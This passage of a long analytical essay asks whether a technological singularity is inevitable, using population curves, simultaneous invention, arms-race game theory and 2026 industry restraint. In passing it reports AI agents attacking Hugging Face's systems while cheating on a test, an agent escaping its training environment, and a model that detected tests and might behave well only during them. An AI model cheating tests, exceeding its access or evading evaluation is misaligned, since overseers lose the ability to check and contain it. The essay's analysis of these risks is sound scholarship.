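The last figure for the actual population is a projection, which INED's *All countries* reproduces. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 8.2 billion. The formula's result is almost sixty times either figure.

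The formula fit well for a long time, and the world's population began to fall behind it only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But the growth rate had peaked 30 years earlier, at about 2.3% in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes. The formula implies a rate of only about 1.6% for that year, so the population was running ahead of the curve, and the curve took three decades of slowing growth to catch up. Checking the formula against population totals in 1985 would have shown a good fit, although growth had stopped accelerating about twenty years earlier. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the process that produced the data is continuing.

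Critics saw early on that the formula had to fail at some point. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) mentions their objection that a population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. That limit by itself can't explain what happened, because the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until 2025, when the predicted population is about 120 billion.

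The population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, and von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended halving it. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads their paper as a partly joking argument that societies can regulate themselves. This seems right, since the original paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as before. But few couples chose smaller families in order to avoid a singularity in 2026. The episode shows that people's choices can change a very long trend, but it is much weaker evidence that humanity can decide together to change one.

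The formula's failure doesn't show that runaway growth is impossible. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) attributes the trend to a loop in which more people produce better technology, which supports more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed. Alexander suggests that AI could restore it by letting people use money to create more researchers. An AI company can copy a program as soon as it can pay for the computers to run it, so there is no obvious counterpart to whatever made families smaller. Whether the copies would then design better programs, and how much better, is the question about amplification, which can't be settled with population figures.

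In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Victor Yakovenko refitted the population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and followed a curve like von Foerster's only from about 1700. A pattern that seemed to hold for two thousand years may therefore have held for less than three hundred. If the curve since 1700 is extended, population becomes infinite in 2030, although it is now growing by less than 1% a year.

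Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the most ambitious of these extrapolations. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. But he thinks that when one levels off, a new technology with a steeper curve takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s, which he calls our "destiny".

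Unlike von Foerster's curve, an exponential curve never becomes infinite, so Kurzweil has to choose the level that counts as a singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he puts it in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. His law also assumes that a new technology will always be ready when the old one reaches its limits. For computer chips, the example he generalizes from, developing those successors took ever larger research budgets, and companies could have stopped paying.

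The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that progress as a whole follows an S-curve and that we are near the middle of it. It is hard to tell from the data whether he is right. On the simplest S-curve, with a ceiling L, a quantity N grows each year at the rate r(1 − N/L), where r is the rate it would have with no ceiling. It grows at 99% of r when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% of r when it is at 10%. Measurements from the early part of the curve are therefore almost useless for estimating how high it will go.

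Modis has also made the opposite mistake, predicting too little growth. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it is now about 92% and still rising. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to flatten. This is a large concession, because there will be no singularity if the curve flattens before machines reach superintelligence.

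### Simultaneous invention

Another argument for a fixed path is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention combines existing things, so once the parts are available and enough able people are at work, somebody will put them together.

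The list is good evidence that the world didn't depend on any one inventor. If Bell had lost interest, people would still have had telephones. The list is weaker evidence about what a whole society can do, because most of these pairs of inventors read the same books and lived in countries that rewarded the same achievements. It also can't show how many possible technologies fail to appear, because it includes only things that somebody invented.

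Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop. The conjecture doesn't specify when this will happen or which device will provide each capability. It also doesn't apply if superintelligence is impossible, or if civilisation collapses and research ends.

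A worldwide ban on one kind of AI wouldn't satisfy the proviso, because research on everything else would continue. So if superintelligence is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that every such ban must eventually fail. The list of simultaneous inventions doesn't support this, since nobody was trying to prevent inventions such as the telephone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still argues for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, because the order in which they arrive matters even if they all arrive.

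### "The future of AI is already written"

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). The entrepreneur Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, quotes their essay at length in order to answer it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Inventions follow quickly once the things they require exist. Enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and GPT-4 followed in 2022.
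2. Most problems have only one efficient solution, so separate societies arrive at the same one. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing independently for over 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, the number zero, currency and a standing army.
3. Societies can hold back a technology only if something else does its job about as well for nearly the same price. They could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Nothing else could do what nuclear weapons do, and many countries built them.
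4. AI that replaces workers has no such substitute. Machines can in principle do any task, AI that replaces people will eventually outcompete AI that assists them, and any nation that refuses to use it will fall far behind.
5. Full automation will therefore come whatever we do, and we can choose only whether to hasten it or to wait for others to begin.

This conclusion is about jobs and doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, but designing AI is also a job. If full automation is unavoidable, machines will eventually do the research that could lead to a singularity. Whether it does will depend on whether they can sustain their gains.

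GPT-4 did follow quickly, but the computing power was available because companies had chosen to buy it. Drago adds that Google freely published the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. He concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. That is a guess, because nobody knows how soon someone else would have done the same for profit. Still, commercial incentives alone don't explain how the industry began.

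The comparison with the Aztecs is weaker evidence for a fixed path than it seems. Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico and Central America knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but built no carts or wheelbarrows. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago disagrees, because people can push carts themselves and the Incas had llamas. He may be wrong about the llamas, but even if the historians are right, the supposedly efficient solution didn't appear. The Aztecs also lacked steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and these differences mattered far more to people in Mexico in 1519 than the street grids that the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common.

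Drago's best objection is to the claim about substitutes. If people give up a technology, the founders of Mechanize can always reply that it must not have offered a decisive advantage, so nothing could count against the claim. To test it fairly, we have to judge how useful a technology looked before we find out whether people developed it.

Drago's own examples don't pass that test either. He describes governments subsidizing renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States reaching the moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. Both cases show that people can make a technology arrive sooner, but not that they will give up a powerful one that has no substitute. For AI, Drago proposes developing systems that help workers, so that replacing them becomes less attractive. This might work as long as a person with such a system can keep up with a machine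 working alone. He thinks that could be a long time, while the founders of Mechanize think it won't last.

The two sides are closer on timing than their titles suggest. The essay allows that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and denies only that people can forgo it altogether. It also invites the reader to help hasten automation. If people can hasten it, the same technologies won't arrive at the same time "regardless of what choices we make now".

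A company can recruit people for something it calls inevitable without contradicting itself, because a person can believe that something will happen anyway and still want it to happen sooner. Drago is suspicious of a company that does this, and compares its founders to Marx, who predicted a revolution and also wrote a pamphlet to start one.

### Technologies that people held back

An invention doesn't always follow when most of what it requires exists, as human cloning shows. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries banned cloning human babies in the following years. Chinese researchers reported two cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggested that primates posed no special obstacle. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

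Human cloning refutes the claim that inventions always follow quickly, since people have left it alone for decades while having most of what they need to do it. But cloning a person offers no great advantage to anyone, because it wouldn't make a company rich or an army stronger. The risks are also appalling. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Superintelligence, if it worked as its developers hope, would be enormously valuable to whoever had it, so we can learn little about AI from cloning.

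Biological weapons are a closer parallel, because outsiders can't easily tell a weapons programme from ordinary research. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, without waiting for other countries, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

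One side therefore gave up the weapons while its main rival cheated on a vast scale. A similar agreement on AI could fail too if nobody could check compliance. But the United States didn't restart its programme, and most countries never had one. The founders of Mechanize could explain this by saying that the United States already had nuclear weapons, which were more reliable. That is plausible, so the case can't show that a country would give up something it had no replacement for.

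Nuclear weapons offered an overwhelming advantage, and this was clear by August 1945. The Soviet Union tested one four years later. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or even 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Dozens of other countries could probably have built them but chose not to, often because an ally promised to protect them or because they had signed the treaty against the weapons' spread. South Africa built six and took them apart.

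This record is better than the essay suggests. Countries can give up an overwhelmingly powerful technology, at least if others offer them security and can check their activities. Building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make in secret. The most advanced AI requires large numbers of specialized chips, which are also hard to hide, though a finished program is much easier to copy than a bomb.

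Limiting the spread of a technology is much easier than preventing it from ever existing. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, rather than 25, and that counts as a success. But if a single project could set off an intelligence explosion, an agreement to prevent one would fail even if only one country broke it. Nobody has prevented a technology that was feasible, had no substitute and gave a decisive advantage to the first to build it. Such technologies are rare, though, and people have seldom tried to stop one before it existed, so this isn't strong evidence that they can't.

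### Whether, when and in what form

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that technology constrains people most at large scales, over long periods, and where groups compete hard. Under those conditions, groups that reject a technology with large military or economic benefits tend to lose to groups that adopt it, or adopt it themselves, even if nobody intends that result. History can therefore look fixed over long periods, although people have much more freedom over a few years or where competition is weak.

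This fits the cases above. Few countries lost anything by banning human cloning, and none has had to reconsider. It also means that whether a technology follows a fixed path depends on competition, not on technology as such. People can sometimes reduce competition, as countries did when they accepted an ally's protection instead of building bombs. Fisher and Severini add that believing in inevitability makes competition worse. They think that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

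Looking at history over long periods also makes it easy to miss how much a delay can matter. If a treaty put off superintelligence from 2050 to 2100, a historian in the year 3000 might hardly notice, but researchers would have had fifty more years to learn how to control such machines.

Even when a technology is bound to arrive, its form may not be fixed. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have burned gas. They use electric motors because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. Cheap refrigeration may well have been inevitable either way. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency.

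For some technologies, the form hardly matters. Different kinds of refrigerator, for example, keep food equally well. But the form AI takes may matter more than when it arrives. Superintelligence might come from machines that design their successors without supervision or from machines that need human approval for each new design, but only the second would give people a chance to stop along the way.

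## Whether competition makes a singularity unavoidable

People could in principle decide never to build machines that design their own successors. Vinge made the best-known argument that they won't in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would be true even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the result, and concluded that if a singularity can happen, it will.

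Cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, reasoned in the same way in a discussion that Chalmers describes in a footnote to *The Singularity*. They discussed whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. By this reasoning, a Chinese more-than-human AI would be a far greater risk to the United States than an American one. Chalmers added that an arms race might follow once people understood what was at stake.

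This reasoning is strongest when one country or company stops alone, because its rivals would carry on. It is weaker when every government enforces a ban, because "someone else" would then have to be a group that could run a huge number of specialized chips without any government finding out. Vinge doesn't explain how a group could do that.

His argument is also hard to reconcile with another in the same essay. He thinks nobody could confine a superhuman machine, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would soon find a way out, and he lists human extinction among the possible results. If he is right, whoever wins the race may not keep the advantage, and a ruler who knew this would have much less reason to race. Vinge could answer that machines short of superintelligence give their owners an advantage, so each step looks worth taking, and nobody knows which step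 is the last safe one. That argument is better, but it relies on ignorance as well as competition, so better ways of measuring the danger would weaken it.

### When racing always pays

A simple game makes the argument exact. Two rivals, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is. The first number in each pair is for the player who chooses the row, and the second is for the rival.

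| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing scores 5 and holding back scores 4. If the rival races, racing scores 2 and holding back scores 0. Racing is better either way, so guessing the rival's intentions doesn't help. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected score is 4p for holding back and 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, for racing. Racing is ahead by 2 − p, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1.

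Both players can work this out, so both race and score 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the leading AI companies see their own position this way, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

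With these scores, Vinge is right about players who choose separately. But the two players could avoid the race if they were able to make a binding agreement to hold back, which both would prefer to racing.

### When the winner may lose control

The score of 5 assumes that the winner keeps control of what it builds. Suppose instead that the winner has a 40% chance of losing control, which scores 0. Winning alone is then worth 0.6 × 5, or 3. Holding back is still worth 4p, but racing is now worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3.

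A player who thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival will hold back should hold back too, because the expected payoff is 2.8, compared with 2.7 for racing. At 60%, the player should race, for an expected payoff of 2.6 instead of 2.4. Two outcomes are stable, because in both of them the players' expectations about each other prove correct. The players both hold back if each is confident enough that the other will, and both race if neither is.

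In this way, belief in inevitability can cause the race that believers expect. Suppose both players start at 70%, and confident books and speeches then persuade them that nobody can stop superintelligence. Each lowers its estimate to 50% and starts to race, even though the machines are no easier to control and the prize is no larger. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent the technology, somebody eventually will. In the prisoner's dilemma this belief would do no harm, because the players would race whatever they believed.

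The threshold of 2/3 depends on the invented scores. If winning alone scores W and the other scores stay the same, holding back is the better choice when p is above 2/(6 − W). Once W reaches 4, no amount of trust is enough, so with these scores a player has to see more than a 20% chance of losing control before trust makes any difference. If racing side by side is also dangerous, and its score falls from 2 to 1, the threshold drops to 1/2. But a rival that loses control might harm everyone, including those who held back. If being left behind scores −1 instead of 0, with the other scores of the second game unchanged, the threshold rises to 3/4.

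More rivals make trust harder. If one racer is enough to make everyone else's restraint useless, a company with four rivals needs all four to hold back. If each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only 41%. For that chance to exceed 2/3, each rival's would have to be slightly above 90%. The least worried rival matters most, because if it is sure that it can control whatever it builds, it will race regardless, and everyone who knows this should expect it to.

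It is not obvious which game the companies are in. In a February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Jordan Schneider asked Anthropic's chief executive what rapid progress would mean for national power. Amodei compared the AI companies are trying to build to a new country of 10 million people, each a Nobel prizewinner in any field. A country that could command such a population would have good reason to want to get it first.

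In July 2026, though, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that nobody had asked them to attack these targets. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also accepts that AI which fully builds its own successors might raise the risk that people lose control. The July attack did little damage and doesn't show how often a superintelligence would escape, but it weakens the assumption that the winner will get the full 5.

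### A race with less and less care

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which every team builds AI and chooses only how careful to be.

Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins without one. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

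Suppose everyone knows every team's ability, enmity is 1, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the next. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success instead of none. If the leader chooses 0.3, the follower can't win, because it would need a safety level below zero. So 0.3 is the highest level the leader can choose without being overtaken. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6, because the follower would have less to gain by overtaking. In general, the leader's highest such level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

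More teams make this worse because the best team is then likely to have a closer rival. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If μ = 1, the gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each must weigh a better chance of winning against a worse result if it wins. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and each extra win is worth e × s more to it than a rival's win. The same cut lowers its payoff by x in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(ne).

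The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these rules when μ and e are both 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Teams know everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In their model, when the maximum ability is 2 instead of 1, two teams that know neither their own ability nor each other's take no risks. To the researchers' surprise, the danger grows as teams learn more about these abilities. Two teams that know they are almost level both cut safety nearly to zero, because a tiny difference will decide the race.

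That last finding doesn't always hold. If two teams have an enmity of one half and μ is still 1, the chance of disaster is zero when they know neither team's ability, rises to 56% when each knows only its own, and falls to 42% when each knows both.

The model shows how a race could go badly even if every team would prefer to be careful. Vinge similarly argues that rules strict enough to keep a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. But the model isn't evidence that a race is unavoidable, because no team in it can decline to build.

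### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. A government that wants to race typically assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. But if they do, a country about to lose has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's project, or even start a war before the project is finished. Racing also leaves less time for safety, so the winner is more likely to lose control. And if the winner keeps control, the few people who command the system could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

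A government that takes all this seriously should value winning alone much less than it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the second game above, and recommend international cooperation.

The main difficulty is that in a trust dilemma, racing is also a stable outcome. Two governments could both read *The Manhattan Trap*, agree with it, and still race because each doubts that the other will hold back. Governments also act on what they believe, so a leader who trusts his engineers will race even if that trust is misplaced. And the threat of sabotage is weaker when one country is so far ahead that it might finish before its rivals notice, although it could hardly be sure of keeping its progress secret.

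The argument still weakens the West Point consensus. The cadets and staff compared an American superintelligence with a Chinese one, which would be an easy choice for an American government if those were the only possibilities. They left out the possibilities that nobody controls the winning superintelligence and that both countries agree to wait.

### What inspections and penalties add

A penalty for racing can change which choice is better, even if nobody becomes more trusting. Suppose inspectors catch a racer with probability q and fine it F points. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is then worth 5 − qF against a rival that holds back, and 2 − qF against one that races. If the expected penalty qF is above 1, holding back is better against a rival that also holds back, so the choice depends on whether each side trusts the other. If qF is above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival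 does. To reach that level when inspectors catch only half of all racers, the penalty would have to be more than 4, almost as much as the whole prize.

Inspections can help without a penalty if the rivals face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, and races from then on if it ever sees the other race. A cheat scores 5 once and then 2 in every later round, whereas an honest player scores 4 in every round. If d is the probability of another round, honesty has the higher expected total score as long as d is above 1/3. Rivals in ordinary business often keep agreements for this reason. Superintelligence might be different, because a decisive victory would leave no later round. The inspectors would have to notice the cheating early enough for the others to respond.

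Amodei's September essay proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would have the same kind of access to a company as its employees and report on whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that the evaluators could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

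Armstrong and his colleagues warn about teams learning how able their rivals are. With this kind of openness, evaluators would mainly report how careful companies are, which could reassure a company that wants to hold back. But it may be hard to report how careful a company is without also revealing how able it is. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and now assesses Anthropic's safety practices, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Such news might make a competitor hurry.

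Competition law is another obstacle, because it makes it risky for companies to agree to develop a product more slowly, even though both games show why such an agreement could help them. Amodei therefore asks governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He also observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. That gives Anthropic an interest in slowing everyone down, which is a reason to have someone else write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

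### Restraint and talk in 2026

If the leading companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, we would expect them to call for rules that bind everyone but to do almost nothing on their own. Their behaviour in 2026 partly fits this prediction.

One of the many calls was an appeal in July by 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). An appeal doesn't slow anything by itself, but the companies depend on these people and would suffer if many of them left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

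In his September essay, published a few days later, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, though not stop. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, though he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release protects people from misuse but does little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a company can still use the unreleased model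 to design the next one.

The September essay also led to commitments that went beyond agreement. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI, its main rival, promised to match it. Players in a trust dilemma need to see that when one moves first, others will follow. However, this promise was easier to make than a promise to pause, and the companies have kept it only in part. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they let evaluators in but don't give them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

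#### Pauses and delays

OpenAI has paused training twice. According to Luisa Rodriguez (2026), it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says that this second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

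Both pauses count as restraint, since OpenAI's rivals were free to continue. But both followed trouble with OpenAI's own models, so the company may have been protecting itself. Even that motive is evidence against the prisoner's dilemma model, which assumes that the winner has nothing to fear from its own machine. OpenAI's willingness to hold back also has limits. Rodriguez reports that the company released Astra although outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a single careless company could lower the standard for others.

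Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It delayed pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work.

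Anthropic's is the clearest case of restraint, because it gave up time and skilled people when no new trouble of its own forced it to, but the sacrifice was small. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days but has so far imposed only 14 days on his own company, and Diario TI notes that he presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One would expect the difference between the two periods from a company that is willing to hold back but afraid to do so alone.

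The measures may also disadvantage Anthropic less than they seem to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of Anthropic's hires choose it for its responsible practices, and that competitors then become interested in them too. If so, the benefits of some restraint make up for its disadvantages. Investors didn't obviously object to the delay either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, though they had fallen the week before and other news about the company was circulating. But in September, AI shares fell after the calls to slow down, and Martin expects market pressure to make a real slowdown difficult.

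Pausing may put an AI company further behind its competitors as AI does more of the research. Rodriguez explains that when OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If thousands of copies of a competitor's AI could do all of that company's research, they might do several months' worth in that time. Companies would then find it hardest to pause just when an intelligence explosion was becoming possible.

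#### A limit without a number

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" if the price was that people could no longer decide their own future.

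This tone differs sharply from that of *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence might require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They did already want the public to decide the limits of such systems democratically, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports. OpenAI's *Our principles* likewise expects periods in which the company will have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers before it continues.

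The November proposal has not yet been put into practice. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Different companies can calculate perplexity in the same way, but further training can make a model better at research without making it better at predicting text, so it might pass a dangerous level unnoticed. Business Standard finds no agreed measure of how far a system may exceed human ability before restrictions apply.

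### Governments and the foreign rival

Companies can't enforce a limit on one another, so any limit depends largely on governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is Vinge's argument, with the assumption that the winner keeps its advantage.

His government has made some effort to address the danger. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and towards further cooperation, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged American companies to accept outside evaluators. A hotline could help the two countries avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who talk regularly might later negotiate an agreement that inspectors could check. But neither government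 has agreed to slow AI development.

Congress may go further. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. Amodei wants the law to let the government pause the development of models that have become too powerful to contain easily. Diario TI reports that he thinks voluntary rules aren't enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger the public. An American law of this kind would change the competition between American companies, but not the competition with China.

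Amodei also supports bills to tighten export controls on advanced chips. In the model from *Racing to the precipice*, tighter controls could make the race safer or more dangerous. The leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, so chip controls help if they increase the American lead proportionally more than they increase hostility. Some hostility is already visible. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development". An American offer to slow down will sound more sincere in Beijing if it would also restrain the Americans.

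In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about competition. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. If he would refuse even then, competition isn't what keeps him from supporting a pause, and verification wouldn't change his mind. A treaty can only help people who want to stop but don't trust each other.

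### Delay and prevention

Every act of restraint in 2026 was a delay. OpenAI paused for a time and Anthropic moved a start date, but neither gave up on building more capable machines. Even Amodei's longer waiting period would only slow an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example of steady 10% gains, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Waiting 14 days after each one would add a little under two years, and waiting 90 days would add about twelve. Either wait would rule out an explosion within weeks, however fast the machines work, but neither would prevent the hundredfold increase. The rule would also have to count small improvements together, because Amodei's version applies only to a much more capable model and a developer could otherwise avoid it by taking many small steps.

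A safety checkpoint can delay a singularity or prevent one. Rodriguez compares it to making builders prove that a skyscraper is safe before they add more floors. If developers take six months to prove that the next model is safe, the checkpoint delays it by six months. If nobody finds a convincing proof, the checkpoint prevents a singularity for as long as governments enforce it. The danger is that companies will pass with a poor proof. About half the time, Astra detected that researchers were testing it, and a model that can detect tests may behave well only during them.

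Prevention also has to last. Suppose a worldwide agreement has a 2% chance of breaking down each year. It would have a 36% chance of surviving for 50 years and a 13% chance of surviving for a century. Unless governments could repair it whenever it failed, such an agreement would probably delay a singularity for a long time rather than prevent it. But governments that can check on one another could achieve a delay of that length despite competition.

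## Civilisational collapse before a singularity

A collapse of civilisation could prevent a singularity even if nobody agreed to stop building more capable machines. Such an agreement would work only for as long as people kept it. In Chalmers's terms, the collapse would be a situational defeater.

A collapse here means a lasting loss of the population, institutions and industry that advanced research needs. It is recoverable if these return and permanent otherwise. An appalling disaster isn't necessarily a collapse. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people alive at the time, but engineers built some of the first electronic computers during it.

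### What a collapse would have to destroy

Frontier AI research is more fragile than civilisation as a whole. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. It prints their finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, each with more than 100,000 parts. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new AI chips while farms, hospitals and power stations elsewhere carried on as before.

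That would be a serious setback for AI, but not a collapse. The chips already in data centres would run for some years, most of the engineers would survive, and governments would have strong reasons to pay for new factories. To stop research for generations, a disaster would also have to prevent people from both running the old chips and rebuilding the factories. A long power failure could make the chips unusable, since a large AI data centre uses as much power as a city.

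Rebuilding depends on skilled people and on the institutions that let them work together. If 90% of humanity died, about 800 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. Some would know how to design a chip, but they would be scattered over the world and most would probably have to grow food, so nobody could assemble the thousands of specialists a chip factory employs. An engineer in the Netherlands builds a machine for a customer in Taiwan because both expect banks to transfer the money, courts to enforce the contract and ships to arrive.

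Much of the knowledge would survive in books and, for a while, on disks. A trained AI model is a file, so people might run it again if they kept copying it and could get suitable computers working. A second industrial civilisation could therefore get from its first computers to advanced AI faster than ours did.

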